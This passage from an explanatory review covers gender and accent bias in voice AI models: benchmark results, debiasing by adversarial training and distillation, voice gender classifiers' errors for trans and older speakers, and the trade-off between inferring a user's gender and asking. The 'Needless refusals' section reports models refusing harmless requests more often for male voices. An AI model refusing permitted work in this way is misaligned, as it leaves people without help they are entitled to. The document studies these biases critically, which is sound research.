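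The paper's firmest results concern accent. Average ratings didn't differ significantly between accents, but when Gemini compared replies in pairs, those to Eastern European voices lost 192 times and won 142 (p = 0.007). Eighteen human judges also ranked replies to Eastern European and Chinese voices significantly below those to US voices. Bokkahalli Satish and colleagues conclude that people detected sharper "intersectional disparities" than the automatic judge did, but their published human results compare only accents, not men with women.

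The poor replies were polite, but they were about half as long as the good ones and mostly lacked specific guidance. Gemini showed no stable preference in 88% of the comparisons of respectfulness. A user who got one of the poor replies would have little reason to suspect a problem.

### Hearing the replies in another voice

*From Seeing it to Experiencing it* (Bokkahalli Satish, Teleki and colleagues, 2026), a related study by much of the same team, makes the result for Eastern European women harder to interpret. It used the same 40 questions, six accents and three models, but without the hesitations. It measured how similar each reply was in meaning to the question and how many words the reply had, rather than using a judge.

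LFM2-Audio's replies to the Eastern European woman were more relevant than its replies to the man (0.77 against 0.65) but 18 words shorter on average. Its replies to the US woman were 11 words longer than those to the US man. The Eastern European woman was worst off on one measure and better off than the man on another. Both papers could be right about her, because a short reply that mostly restates her problem would be very similar to her question but of little use to her. OmniVinci's replies were slightly more relevant for the man in five of the six accents, but a split at least that uneven, favoring either sex, would occur by chance about 22% of the time. Qwen3-Omni's replies varied the least.

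The researchers also had 24 people speak questions aloud and receive replies, sometimes after software had converted their voice to another accent or gender. Another 19 listened to recorded conversations. For harmless replies, people who used a converted voice rated their trust in the AI about half a point higher on a five-point scale than the listeners did.

The researchers chose the replies in advance and assigned them to voices at random, but some participants still thought they had noticed gender bias. One wrote that the AI "seems to offer more advice when the voice is masculine", and another that it was gentler because of a more feminine voice. These comments show how people interpret a reply, but they are almost no evidence of how the models treat men and women. A single conversation is also poor evidence of whether a model is biased.

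### Needless refusals

A model can also treat people differently by refusing to help. For *AOR-Bench*, Yang, Chun and colleagues (2026) tested this with speech that sounds harmful on its own but is harmless given the background noise, such as a violent line spoken over the sounds of a game. They made 500 of these clips, then varied the speaker's gender, emotion and speed to bring the total to 3,000.

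Two of the 12 models refused requests more often when the voice was male. Qwen3-Omni needlessly refused 49.8% of requests in a male voice and 41.8% in a female one, and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Omni refused 48.1% and 41.7%. Yang and colleagues picked these two as examples and found no consistent pattern across all 12, though these two may associate men with violence. The clips are unusual because each contains a request that sounds dangerous. In *VIBE*'s more ordinary tasks, refusal rates hardly differed between groups.

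### When men and women ask different things

All of the comparisons so far kept the words the same. When the words vary, differences in what speakers ask can look like differences in how the model treats them. Liu (2026) showed this in *Measuring Fairness in Large Audio Language Models via Semantic-Aware Bias Estimation*, using a simulation in which gender had no effect.

Female voices read 200 easy questions and 800 hard ones, and male voices read 800 easy and 200 hard. Liu then drew a score for each answer at random, with an average of 6 for easy questions and 5 for hard ones, whoever was speaking. The expected averages are

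men: 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 5 = 5.8
women: 0.2 × 6 + 0.8 × 5 = 5.2.

In the simulated data, men's scores were 1.124 times as high as women's (95% confidence interval 1.103 to 1.144). An auditor who looked only at the averages would have wrongly reported a clear bias.

The proposed correction is a regression that estimates the effect of gender while holding the meaning of the question fixed. To represent the meaning, Liu ran the text of each question through Qwen2-Audio and compressed the model's internal vectors to eight numbers. Adding these numbers to the regression removed the false bias, lowering the ratio to 1.003 or 1.000, depending on how the vectors were extracted.

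On real recordings, the choice of speakers mattered at least as much. In one part of LibriSpeech, a collection of people reading audiobooks, Qwen2-Audio made more transcription errors for women than for men (4.47% against 3.21%). In another part, it made more for men (6.89% against 5.93%). Both gaps stopped being significant once the regression accounted for differences between individual speakers, even before it accounted for meaning. The two parts had only 40 and 33 speakers, reading different texts, so we can learn little from them about whether the model treats men and women equally.

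For *RedVox* (Savoldi, Papi and colleagues, 2026), 52 researchers recorded harmful or stereotyped statements in five languages, and eight models replied freely to a typed follow-up, such as whether the statement might be true. The replies showed no systematic difference between male and female speakers. This result is reassuring, but it is limited by the same problem as above. Each participant recorded a separate share of the statements, so an uneven division could hide a gap as easily as create one.

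### Why free answers show more

Part of the reason is that combining answers into broader options can reduce the distance between two groups or leave it unchanged, but can't increase it. In the hobby example, the score was 40. If the only options were "outdoors" for hiking and "indoors" for everything else, men would get the outdoor option 50% of the time and women 30%, for a score of 20. The difference between yoga and martial arts would vanish because both count as indoors. *VIBE*'s score also counts any difference between the groups, while a stereotype score such as Spoken StereoSet's can average out to show no bias if a model follows some stereotypes and reverses others.

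Answer format explains only part of the difference in results, though. Holtermann and colleagues found clear voice effects when models chose between two options, while *The Voice Behind the Words* found no general advantage for either gender when models answered freely. The two tests also differ in what the model has to talk about. Holtermann and colleagues asked which term best described the speaker. In *The Voice Behind the Words*, the speaker asks how to get a refund, and the question itself determines most of a good answer. *VIBE*'s tasks are much closer to the test Holtermann and colleagues used.

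Several of these tests included Qwen2-Audio, which makes it useful for comparing their results. The speaker's voice hardly affected its choices on Spoken StereoSet, yet in *VIBE* it scored 37.96 on stories and 16.56 on hobbies.

Some other models may show little effect because they can't detect the speaker's gender. Holtermann and colleagues found stereotyped choices mainly in models that could name the speaker's gender. LLaMA-Omni identified it correctly 36% of the time and Voxtral 53.5%, and neither showed a significant bias. This may help explain why the voice had so little effect in the three-category test by Choi, Seol and colleagues, in which all six models were versions of LLaMA-Omni or LLaMA-Omni 2. But better detection doesn't reliably mean more bias. When Al Ali and colleagues ran the two-option test, Qwen3-Omni identified gender correctly 99.9% of the time and had a log odds ratio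 of 0.24, while Qwen2-Audio was correct 81.5% of the time and had a ratio of 0.40. A model apparently needs some information about gender to discriminate by voice, but other factors affect how much it then discriminates.

### Which commercial models have been tested

Most of the evidence comes from open models, which researchers can run themselves. A growing number of studies include OpenAI's and Google's voice models, but few of them examine everyday advice.

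*Evaluating Bias in Spoken Dialogue LLMs for Real-World Decisions and Recommendations* (2025) reports that the speaker's age, gender and accent influenced the decisions and recommendations of both open and closed models. *MedVoiceBias* (2025) compared how often models recommended surgery to different groups of patients. *When Entanglement Lower-Bounds Disparity* (Shamsaie and Modarressi, 2026) tested two newer systems that reply in speech, using 120 texts in 24 synthetic voices.

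| Study | Commercial models | Behaviour tested |
|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Advice, stories and profiles |
| Holtermann and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash, GPT-4o Audio | Descriptions of the speaker |
| Liu and colleagues | GPT-4o Audio, Gemini 2.5 Live | Naming the speaker's gender, summaries |
| *MedVoiceBias* | GPT-4o-mini Audio, Gemini 2.0 and 2.5 Flash | Recommendations of surgery |
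| Yang and colleagues | GPT-Audio and GPT-Audio-mini, Gemini 2.0 and 2.5 Flash-Lite, Gemini 3 Flash | Needless refusals |
| Savoldi and colleagues | GPT-realtime-2, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Pro | Replies to harmful or stereotyped statements |
| Shamsaie and Modarressi | GPT-realtime-2, Gemini 3.1 Flash Live | Comprehension, speaking style, changes in replies |

After subtracting random variation, Shamsaie and Modarressi found that changing only the voice altered GPT-realtime-2's replies 23% as much as changing the text did, and Gemini's 19% as much. That is a surprisingly large effect for identical words, but the measure combines gender with age and accent, and it counts changes in the pitch, energy and speed of the spoken reply as well as in its content. They also found that both systems recognised the speaking style (cheerful or bored, for example) five to six percentage points more accurately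 in female voices. Neither finding shows whether GPT-realtime-2 suggests different hobbies to men and women who ask for one.

The only commercial model with a *VIBE* score is Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which is small, cheap and from an older generation. Holtermann and colleagues found the strongest bias in larger and more capable models, so without tests there is no good reason to assume that its successors would do better.

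## Whether models can use gender only where it matters

On the context view, an ideal model would ignore the speaker's gender when recommending a restaurant and use it when giving advice about iron intake. Ambilduke, Brun and colleagues built a benchmark, BASIS-Bench, to test both behaviours in the same models. Al Ali, Libovický and Lauscher tried to train three models to stop stereotyping without making them ignore gender entirely.

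In the first study, three of eight models responded to the speaker's gender far more on health and product questions than on stereotyped ones, but their instructions specified when to do so. In the second study, removing gender information reduced the bias. Trying to remove the bias while keeping the information barely worked on the two newer models.

### What counts as personalisation

*ParaS2S* (Yang, Tu and colleagues, 2025), the benchmark that rewards unrequested tailoring, gives the example of someone asking for help choosing gym clothes. Its ideal answer for a man suggests tank tops and shorts, and the one for a woman suggests sports bras and leggings, although neither speaker mentioned gender. Ambilduke and colleagues accept such a difference only if the user has asked for it.

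Their rule draws on *Stereotype or Personalization?* (Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues, 2024), a study of race in text chatbots. The chatbots made racially stereotyped recommendations whether users had revealed their race deliberately or through incidental cues, and the replies did not acknowledge that race had influenced the recommendations.

For the stereotype half of BASIS-Bench, Ambilduke and colleagues started from Spoken StereoSet and discarded about half of its gender items, leaving 242. One discarded item was about dressing for a company gala, and its continuations offered either a dress and high heels or a suit. A model could choose between them by recognising the speaker's gender, without relying on a stereotype about character or ability. About six synthetic voices read each remaining item, and the models received the options in every possible order, which removes the position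 bias that affected earlier results.

The other half consists of questions where the researchers want the answer to differ by the speaker's gender. Claude Opus wrote 200 health requests and 100 product requests, GPT-5.6 filtered them, and nine synthetic voices read the ones that passed, producing 2,071 recordings. In one health item, the speaker asks whether to take an iron supplement just in case. One answer explains that men usually don't need it, and the other that low iron is more common in women who menstruate. In a product item, the speaker wants a saddle for long bike rides, and the model chooses between a men's and a women's version. Each item has two options, so guessing scores 50%.

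Each model answered under four conditions: the recording alone, the recording with the speaker's gender stated in writing, a transcript alone, and a transcript with the gender stated. A model that fails with the recording alone but succeeds when the gender is also stated can match answers to genders, so it is failing either to hear the gender or to apply what it hears. A model that lets gender affect its answers in both halves of the benchmark can't tell when gender is relevant.

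### Scores with and without a stated gender

The first column of figures in the table shows how often each model correctly named the speaker's gender when asked directly. The other columns show the percentage of health and product questions it answered correctly, for women and then for men.

| Model | Names the gender | Transcript only | Recording only | Recording and stated gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
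| Audio Flamingo 3 | 88.2 / 98.7 | 60.5 / 39.3 | 63.3 / 42.7 | 99.4 / 92.3 |
| Audio Flamingo Next | 92.2 / 88.6 | 64.1 / 35.8 | 69.6 / 36.3 | 99.2 / 96.6 |
| DeSTA2.5 | 99.9 / 93.8 | 71.4 / 28.5 | 95.6 / 50.8 | 99.9 / 97.0 |
| MOSS-Audio | 100 / 96.7 | 79.5 / 20.1 | 92.7 / 43.8 | 100 / 99.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 93.0 / 84.4 | 65.6 / 34.3 | 66.8 / 40.8 | 99.7 / 98.0 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 98.1 / 95.6 | 74.5 / 24.9 | 81.6 / 40.1 | 99.5 / 97.8 |
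| Step-Audio 2 | 55.7 / 98.2 | 67.5 / 32.1 | 66.5 / 33.9 | 92.5 / 75.0 |
| Voxtral | 92.4 / 11.9 | 79.7 / 17.9 | 74.8 / 26.4 | 100 / 99.9 |

All eight models preferred the answers for women even when they had only a transcript. On average, they chose these answers 78% of the time on health questions and 59% on products. Ambilduke and colleagues find this puzzling and attribute it to the backbones. The wording may also contribute, since the answer for women fits a worried question better in both of the health examples they print. It treats the speaker's worry as justified, while the answer for men plays it down.

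This preference makes the scores for women look better than they are. On health questions, Qwen3-Omni gave the right answer to 91% of women who spoke, but it also gave the women's answer to 74% of men. To see what the voice contributed, we can subtract one rate from the other:

gap = P(women's answer | female voice) − P(women's answer | male voice).

The gap equals the accuracy for women plus the accuracy for men, minus 100%. It is 0 for a model that ignores the voice, however often it picks one answer over the other, and 100 points for a model that always adapts correctly. DeSTA2.5's gap is 46 points, MOSS-Audio's is 37 and Qwen3-Omni's is 22. The other five models have gaps of less than 8 points.

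Ambilduke and colleagues conclude that models make limited use of the gender they hear. That is right for most of the eight models, but DeSTA2.5 and MOSS-Audio changed many of their answers depending on the speaker's voice.

The failures also have different causes. Voxtral called 88% of the men female when asked for their gender, so it had trouble detecting or reporting gender. Audio Flamingo 3 named the gender correctly for most speakers of both sexes, yet the voice changed its answers by only 6 points. It could recognise gender from a voice and match an answer to a stated gender, but it rarely matched its answer to the speaker's voice.

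The near-perfect scores with a stated gender are weaker evidence of knowledge than they seem. The prompt said which gender the answer should suit, and the options contained phrases such as "For a man". A model could score 100% by matching the words, without knowing anything about the topic of the question, such as iron or saddles.

### The same models on stereotyped questions

Ambilduke and colleagues measure stereotyping with a score from StereoSet that runs from 0 to 100, where 100 means the model chose stereotyped and anti-stereotyped continuations equally often. They calculate it separately for male and female speakers, which prevents a stereotyped result for women and an anti-stereotyped one for men from cancelling out in an average.

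However, the score combines content-triggered and voice-triggered bias. Qwen3-Omni scored 73 for women and 74 for men, which puts it among the most stereotyped of the eight models. It chose the female-typed continuation for 61.3% of women and 61.1% of men, so its preference had almost nothing to do with the speaker's voice.

The gap also distinguishes the two here. The next table shows the gap in percentage points for both halves of the benchmark, calculated from the published scores.

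| Model | Health and products, recording only | Stereotypes, recording only | Health and products, gender stated | Stereotypes, gender stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 6.0 | 2.4 | 91.7 | 4.4 |
| Audio Flamingo Next | 5.9 | 1.0 | 95.8 | 11.6 |
| DeSTA2.5 | 46.4 | 3.8 | 96.9 | 8.3 |
| MOSS-Audio | 36.5 | 6.7 | 99.3 | 10.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 7.6 | −0.3 | 97.7 | 6.9 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 21.7 | 0.2 | 97.3 | 12.4 |
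| Step-Audio 2 | 0.4 | 2.7 | 67.5 | 9.3 |
| Voxtral | 1.2 | −0.1 | 99.9 | 11.9 |

With the recording alone, the voice had little effect on stereotyped choices. Only MOSS-Audio's gap was larger than the margin of error, which is about 5 points if the answers are treated as independent. DeSTA2.5, MOSS-Audio and Qwen3-Omni responded far more to the voice on the health and product questions.

This is more encouraging than the published conclusion that models better at personalising also stereotype more. That conclusion is based on the StereoSet score, which partly reflects preferences a model has whoever is speaking. There may still be some trade-off, since the two models with the largest gaps on health and products also have the largest gaps on stereotypes. The correlation between the two recording-only columns is about 0.64, but with eight models it would have to exceed 0.71 to be significant.

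When the prompt stated the speaker's gender without telling the model to use it, the average gap on stereotypes rose from about 2 points to 9. With a transcript in place of the recording, the average gap was 16 points, and Qwen3-Omni's reached 28. Ambilduke and colleagues conclude that the stereotypes come mostly from the backbones, and these figures support that conclusion.

This matters for the ask-first view because a user who answers a question about gender puts a written label into the conversation, and in this test a label produced more stereotyping than a voice did. An assistant that asks a user's sex before answering a question about iron would need a way to keep the reply from influencing its later suggestions about hobbies or jobs.

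### Instructions to adapt

BASIS-Bench doesn't establish that any model can judge when gender is relevant, because its two halves used different instructions. On the health and product questions, Ambilduke and colleagues told the model that it could adapt to the speaker, and then told it to choose an answer according to the characteristics it perceived in the voice. On the stereotype items, they told it only to choose an appropriate continuation. A model that can't judge relevance could therefore produce a large gap on the health and product questions and a small one on the stereotype items just by following the instructions.

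This follows from their rule about requests, but someone who asks about iron supplements is unlikely to also ask the model to consider their voice. The results don't show whether DeSTA2.5 would adapt its answer without the instruction. In the earlier test without that instruction, Qwen2.5-Omni seldom adapted its replies.

Ambilduke and colleagues could test which explanation is right by swapping the instructions between the two tasks. If DeSTA2.5 started giving men and women stereotyped continuations once the prompt mentioned adapting to the voice, its apparent selectivity would come from the prompt. If its continuations still didn't depend on gender, and its answers about iron did even without that instruction, the model itself would be distinguishing where gender is relevant.

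*MedVoiceBias* provides some evidence about how models make health decisions when they aren't told to adapt to the speaker. Six models received audio descriptions of 170 clinical cases in different voices and decided whether the patient needed surgery. When they answered immediately, three of the six recommended surgery at significantly different rates for men and women. DeSTA2.5 had the largest difference, with rates of 93.5% for men and 83.7% for women in the results table (the paper's text gives slightly different figures). When the models had to name a likely disease first, the differences shrank to 2 percentage points or less, and none was significant.

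The original differences may not have been stereotypes, though. Some conditions that need surgery are more common in one sex, and the study doesn't give separate correct answers for a man and a woman with the same symptoms. The extra step also changed the decisions for everyone. DeSTA2.5 went from recommending surgery in most cases to recommending it in about a fifth, so the smaller gender difference may be one effect of a broader change.

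### Training an encoder to hide gender

If models don't reliably ignore gender when they should, a developer could try to remove cues to it from the recording. The simplest way is to change the pitch. Holtermann and colleagues took the highest-pitched eighth of their voices and lowered them to the typical pitch of the lowest-pitched eighth. Gemini 2.5 Pro then chose female-typed adjectives about 47% of the time for both the lowered voices and the naturally low ones.

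But pitch is only one cue to gender. When Al Ali and colleagues shifted every recording to the same median pitch, Qwen3-Omni still correctly identified the speaker's gender 66% of the time. Its score on MMAU, a test of general audio understanding, fell from 75.0% to 69.3%.

They turned instead to adversarial training, which trains two parts of a system toward opposing goals. They averaged the speech encoder's vectors for each recording into one vector and trained a temporary classifier to predict the speaker's gender from it. The classifier adjusted its weights to reduce its errors, but the software reversed the sign of the error signal before it reached the encoder, so the encoder adjusted its weights to increase those errors.

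An encoder could defeat the classifier by producing noise, which would also make the model useless. To prevent this, the researchers trained the encoder on ordinary audio tasks at the same time. In effect, the encoder minimised

γ × L(reply) − α × L(gender),

where L(reply) is the model's error on those tasks, L(gender) is the classifier's error, and γ and α set the balance between them. The minus sign rewards the encoder for hiding gender. The adapter and backbone stayed fixed, and the researchers threw the classifier away afterwards.

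Training used only 4,000 recordings. The researchers trained with 48 combinations of settings, saved four versions of the model from each, and kept those that named the speaker's gender correctly less than 60% of the time. From these, they chose the one with the best MMAU score.

### Keeping the hearing and losing the bias

A model that can't detect a speaker's gender can't use it where it matters, so Al Ali and colleagues added a second stage. They used distillation, training a fresh copy of the original model (the student) to imitate two teachers. The student learns to match the probabilities a teacher assigns to each possible next word, which contain more information than the teacher's final answer.

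The original model was the teacher for general audio tasks, including questions about the speaker's gender. The gender-unaware model was the teacher for 34 prompts that invite a stereotype without stating one. In one, the user has seen the speaker going into a CEO's office and asks what they were doing there. The student kept the original encoder, so it could still detect gender, and training changed only small weights added to its backbone. Ideally, it would learn to answer prompts that invite a stereotype as if it couldn't detect the speaker's gender.

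The researchers measured bias with Holtermann and colleagues' two-option test. The fourth column below shows how much more often the model chose male-typed terms for men than for women, converted to percentage points.

| Model | Names the gender | Bias (log odds ratio) | Bias (points) | MMAU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio, original | 81.5% | 0.40 | 10.0 | 42.1% |
| Qwen2-Audio, after adversarial training | 46.0% | 0.10 | 2.6 | 46.6% |
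| Qwen2-Audio, after distillation | 70.4% | 0.23 | 5.8 | 41.3% |
| Qwen3-Omni, original | 99.9% | 0.24 | 6.0 | 75.0% |
| Qwen3-Omni, after adversarial training | 54.5% | 0.10 | 2.5 | 71.3% |
| Qwen3-Omni, after distillation | 99.9% | 0.22 | 5.4 | 76.2% |

Adversarial training removed more than half of the bias in Qwen3-Omni and Qwen2-Audio. Qwen3-Omni lost about 4 points of general ability, while Qwen2-Audio gained about 4, perhaps because it learned something new from the training tasks. Bias fell less in Nemotron-3-Nano-Omni, where the log odds ratio went from 0.25 to 0.18.

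Distillation was much less successful. Qwen2-Audio lost close to half of its bias but also became worse at identifying the speaker's gender. Qwen3-Omni did not become worse at this, but it kept nearly all of its bias.

Even Qwen3-Omni's small improvement is doubtful. Al Ali and colleagues saved 80 versions of the distilled model, and 69 of them were more biased than the original. They reported the least biased version that met their standards for gender detection and general ability, choosing it with the same test they used for the final result. With 80 versions to choose from, one would probably seem slightly less biased than the original by luck. A fair test would have measured the chosen version again on new recordings.

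The researchers blame SIFT-50M, the dataset that supplied the general audio tasks. Some of its answers are openly stereotyped. In one, a speaker's female gender makes the tone "nurturing" and the message "less authoritative". These answers can't be the whole explanation, because for the distillation stage the researchers kept only the dataset's questions and had the original model write new answers. They suggest that the questions themselves may still encourage short, confident guesses about the speaker. The student also spent half of its training learning from the original model, biases included, which can't have helped.

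### Gender information that survived the training

The adversarially trained models could still detect gender, even though their accuracy was close to the 50% expected from guessing. Nemotron scored 50.8% because it declined to answer for 37% of the recordings. When it did answer, it was right 81% of the time.

Qwen3-Omni never declined to answer. It called 95.5% of the speakers female and was right 54.5% of the time. Since there were equal numbers of men and women, practically every speaker it called male must have been a man. It therefore correctly identified about 44 of the 485 men and mislabeled almost no women, which a model with no information about gender could not have done. The training seems to have made Qwen3-Omni much more inclined to answer "female" without removing all of its information about gender. This may be why some bias remained.

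Al Ali and colleagues argue that a gender-unaware model should ideally decline to answer questions that depend on the speaker's gender. Qwen3-Omni did nearly the opposite, and a man who asked it about his chromosomes might get a confident answer meant for a woman. When the researchers had the models describe a speaker's voice, Qwen2-Audio and Nemotron used the wrong pronoun more often than before, while Qwen3-Omni used fewer pronouns. Qwen3-Omni therefore avoided gender in descriptions but guessed it when answering questions, which suggests that declining to answer has to be trained separately from recognizing a speaker's gender.

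### The cost of removing gender

Suppose adversarial training worked so well that no classifier could tell men from women more than 55% of the time from the encoder's output. On questions with one right answer for men and another for women, the model then couldn't use the voice to answer correctly more than 55% of the time, however good its backbone or prompt. If it could, its answers would serve as a better classifier. Removing gender therefore limits the useful effect along with the harmful one.

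After adversarial training, a model can still learn a user's gender from her words if she says "I'm a woman". Someone who wants models to ask first therefore loses fairly little when gender is removed from the voice signal, but supporters of the context view want a model to hear the voice precisely so that it can use that information.

Strengthening gender information carries the opposite risk, that the model may start to stereotype. In *ParaS2S*, training raised Kimi-Audio's score for responding to gender from 3.1 to 4.2 out of 5. Like the work on layer-by-layer training covered earlier, *ParaS2S* reports no results on whether stereotyping also increased.

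Text models face the same dilemma even when the gender is written down. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, tested ten of them on questions where social groups should be treated differently, such as who is subject to the US military draft, and on matching questions where they should not. Telling models to be unbiased nearly always made them worse at recognising real differences. Some models that had correctly said women were overrepresented in an occupation then said that neither sex was. Encouraging models to recognise differences had the reverse effect and led them to draw more unwarranted distinctions.

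### A test of selective use

Wang and colleagues use two scores, and a test of audio models needs something similar:

difference awareness = correct distinctions / questions that need one

contextual awareness = correct distinctions / (correct distinctions + unwarranted distinctions).

Neither measure is enough alone. A model that treats all speakers alike scores 0 on the first. A model that always distinguishes by gender, and does so correctly whenever a distinction is needed, scores 1 on the first but only 0.5 on the second if half the questions need a distinction.

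For audio, the gap between female and male voices serves the same purpose. A model that uses gender selectively would show a gap close to 100 points on questions whose answer depends on gender and close to 0 on stereotyped ones. Both kinds of question would need the same speakers and instructions, with no mention of gender in the prompt. The three-category test by Choi and colleagues had roughly this design, but the models they tested hardly responded to the voice on any kind of question. BASIS-Bench has better items and more capable models, but uses different instructions for each half. Al Ali and colleagues measured stereotyping before and after training but had no questions where gender should change the answer. They instead tested whether the model could still name the speaker's gender, which is a poor substitute, as the results for Audio Flamingo 3 show.

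To measure a gap to within 2 points, researchers would need about 4,800 independent answers for each gender, several times what BASIS-Bench has. They would also have to separately count replies that cover both cases, because a model that gives only such replies has a gap of 0.

It would also help to test directly whether models can judge when gender is relevant. In *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026), Zhang, Wang and colleagues had ten text models first decide whether a situation called for equal or different treatment, and then answer given that decision. In 28 of 40 combinations of model and dataset, this method recognised warranted differences better than answering directly, reviewing a first answer, reading definitions of the two principles, or seeing a pair of worked examples. Zhang and colleagues suggest that models often have knowledge of the relevant difference but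 default to equal treatment because it is simpler.

The two steps can fail independently. When Zhang and colleagues corrected a model's first decision, its final answers did not always improve and sometimes got worse.

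## Whether a voice is good enough evidence of gender

A model that can tell when a speaker's gender matters must still identify that gender correctly. For most adults, good classifiers identify the intended gender from the voice about 98% of the time, so supporters of the ask-first view are too pessimistic in thinking that a voice can't settle the matter. Their case is much stronger for transgender and non-binary speakers, and for questions about the body, where even a correct guess can lead to a wrong answer.

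### How classifiers do on different voices

In *Speech After Gender*, Netzorg, Cote and colleagues (2024) trained two classifiers on recordings of people reading English sentences. The classifiers were correct on 97.0% and 99.1% of the test recordings. The best classifier that Doukhan, Devauchelle and colleagues (2024) built for *Voice Passing* was 98.1% accurate on French radio and television speech. Its accuracy fell with the speaker's age, from 99.3% for people aged 20–35 to 96.0% for those over 65. In the oldest group, the published figures imply that it misclassified about 6% of women and 2% of men.

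A simpler classifier in *Whose Voice Speaks Volumes?* (2024) scored 90% overall but only 64% to 88% across seven age groups. These figures must come from different tests, because an overall score can't be higher than every group's score. The scores still varied widely by age.

Some apparent errors are mistakes in the labels. In *Moving towards non-binary gender Identification via analysis of system errors*, Ellis, Goetze and Christensen (2023) played people the 408 clips that a 99.29% accurate classifier got wrong, mixed with 100 it got right. For 10 clips, everyone who rated them disagreed with the label, and software that judged faces had labelled part of the data. Some listeners also placed a voice about halfway between male and female and said they were at least 85% confident, an answer that a classifier with two outputs can't give.

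The results for transgender women are very different. Doukhan and colleagues recorded 20 cisgender speakers and 21 trans women reading the same text, and asked 57 listeners to identify the gender of each voice. The listeners made almost no mistakes about the cisgender speakers. They heard the trans women as female 47.6% of the time and as male 47.4%, and took nearly twice as long to decide. All the trans women were in voice therapy and none had had surgery on the larynx, so these percentages could be different for trans women in general.

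Doukhan and colleagues then tuned their models to predict what share of listeners would call a voice female. The best model explained 94% of the variation in that share among the trans women, while pitch alone explained 49%. Such predictions are useful for someone in voice therapy who wants to know how strangers will hear her. But better classifiers won't solve the problem of misgendering, because a classifier that matches listeners perfectly will misgender every woman whom listeners misgender.

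Speakers can also change how a classifier labels their gender by altering their voice. Netzorg and colleagues had three trans-feminine voice teachers read six sentences in up to 27 voices each, varying their pitch, resonance and vocal heaviness. For every teacher, the classifiers' outputs ranged from almost certainly female to almost certainly male. Few users have that much control, so the test is weak evidence of how often errors occur in practice. In a focus group for *Exploring Gender Bias in AI for Personalized Medicine*, a trans woman described a more ordinary experience. She practised a more feminine voice, and voice recognition identified her as a boy.

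*TMASC* (Wong, 2026) surveyed 196 transmasculine people, 66 of whom sent recordings. Most of those 66 considered their voice in between male and female. Those who called their voice "somewhat male" had a lower average pitch than those who called it "very male", whereas a classifier based on pitch would rate the lower voices as more male. Pitch was also difficult to measure. Two standard programs gave averages of 151 and 119 hertz for the same recordings, a difference equal to 40% of the usual gap between men and women.

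A classifier that offers only "male" and "female" is wrong about every non-binary speaker. *Gender-ambiguous voice generation through feminine speaking style transfer in male voices* (2024) cites evidence that non-binary speakers' pitch and formants fall between those of cisgender men and women, so the classifier's output for them may also be unstable.

Gender classifiers score surprisingly high on children's voices, given how much boys' and girls' voices overlap. *Layer-Wise Analysis of Self-Supervised Representations for Age and Gender Classification* (Sinha, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) reports 95.0% on one collection of recordings and 98.2% on another. But these are the best scores from many settings, and the classifiers were trained on children's voices, which a general assistant may not have been. The first score is based on 129 recordings. The second collection has 5,180 recordings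 of only 76 children, and the paper doesn't say whether the same child could appear in both the training and test data. If so, the classifier may have partly learned to recognise individual children.

### Why synthetic voices are too easy

Choi et al. and Liu et al. report near-perfect classifier scores, which confirm that their test voices sounded as intended. The scores are poor evidence about real users, because the researchers picked the voices from a synthesiser's catalogue of male and female speakers and so excluded anyone whose voice might confuse a classifier.

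There were also very few voices, only eight in Choi and colleagues' test. Even if the eight had been people picked at random, and a classifier had got them all right, its true error rate e could be as high as 31%, since

(1 − e)⁸ = 0.05 when e ≈ 0.31.

Researchers could add synthetic copies of transgender people's voices, but would have to check the copies carefully. *No-Shot Text-to-Speech* (2026) compared copies of queer and transgender voices with copies of other voices. Listeners found the queer and transgender copies less faithful with two synthesisers and more faithful with three others. Automatic similarity scores were inconsistent with the listeners' judgements and with one another.

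### What a wrong guess costs

As a hypothetical, take an assistant with one million users that classifies 98% of them correctly. It makes a wrong assumption about

1,000,000 × (1 − 0.98) = 20,000 people.

The errors would fall more heavily on some users than on others. Suppose the software misjudges the gender of 10,000 of the users half the time, as listeners in the French study did with the trans women's voices. This group makes up 1% of the users but has 5,000 of the errors, a quarter of the total. Everyone else has an error rate of about 1.5%. Because a person's voice changes little from day to day, the assistant will probably keep making the same mistake with the same people.

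The harm from a wrong guess depends on how the assistant uses it. A bad film suggestion wastes a few seconds. Calling a woman "Mr" can be hurtful, especially if it happens every day, but she will notice immediately and can correct it. A wrong medical answer is worse because the user may not notice the error. A trans man who hears that men rarely need extra iron could ignore the symptoms of a deficiency.

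Let C be the harm of a wrong guess and B the bother of being asked. If asking removes the error, it is the better choice when

e × C > B.

With an error rate of 2%, asking is justified only if a wrong guess is more than 50 times as bad as a question. Many medical errors would be that bad, but a wrong "Mr" might not be for most users. For someone whose gender the software gets wrong half the time, a wrong guess has to be only twice as bad as a question. An assistant could ask only when its classifier has low confidence, which would help people with in-between voices but not a woman whom the classifier labels as a man with high confidence.

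### When the right gender gives the wrong answer

A woman with complete androgen insensitivity has XY chromosomes and internal testes. Her body doesn't respond to testosterone, so her voice usually sounds female, and she may not learn of the condition until her periods fail to start. A model that infers from her voice that she is a woman is correct, but if it then tells her that she has XX chromosomes and ovaries, both claims are false.

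A more common example is Klinefelter syndrome. Between one in 500 and one in 1,000 boys are born with XXY chromosomes, and many never find out. If half of the million users are men, a model with a perfect gender classifier would still wrongly tell 500 to 1,000 of them that their chromosomes are XY. The answer about gonads can also be wrong if the user has had surgery.

Health advice has a milder form of the same problem. How much iron an adult needs depends largely on menstruation and pregnancy, and after menopause women need about as much as men. To use the voice, a model has to infer perceived gender from the sound, sex from perceived gender, and whether the person menstruates from sex. It would do better to ask about menstruation and pregnancy, or to give the amount for each case.

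A model could cover the different cases by answering the chromosome question like this: "Most women have two X chromosomes and most men have an X and a Y. Transgender people usually have the chromosomes typical of their sex at birth, and some people have other combinations, such as XXY. You can only find out which you have with a genetic test."

"Cannot be determined" is therefore literally true for chromosomes, but it would still be a poor reply because the user learns nothing from it. This answer counts as a failure on the context view but may be correct on the ask-first view.

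### The case against asking

The reply about chromosomes takes nearly 20 seconds to say aloud, whereas "XY" takes one second. In a US survey of 1,000 people by Holtermann and colleagues, 56% named speed as an advantage of voice over typing, so an assistant that keeps asking for clarification would lose much of its appeal. Many users will also expect it to infer their gender from their voice, as human listeners usually do, and a woman whom callers have always addressed as "madam" may find it strange or even insulting to be asked.

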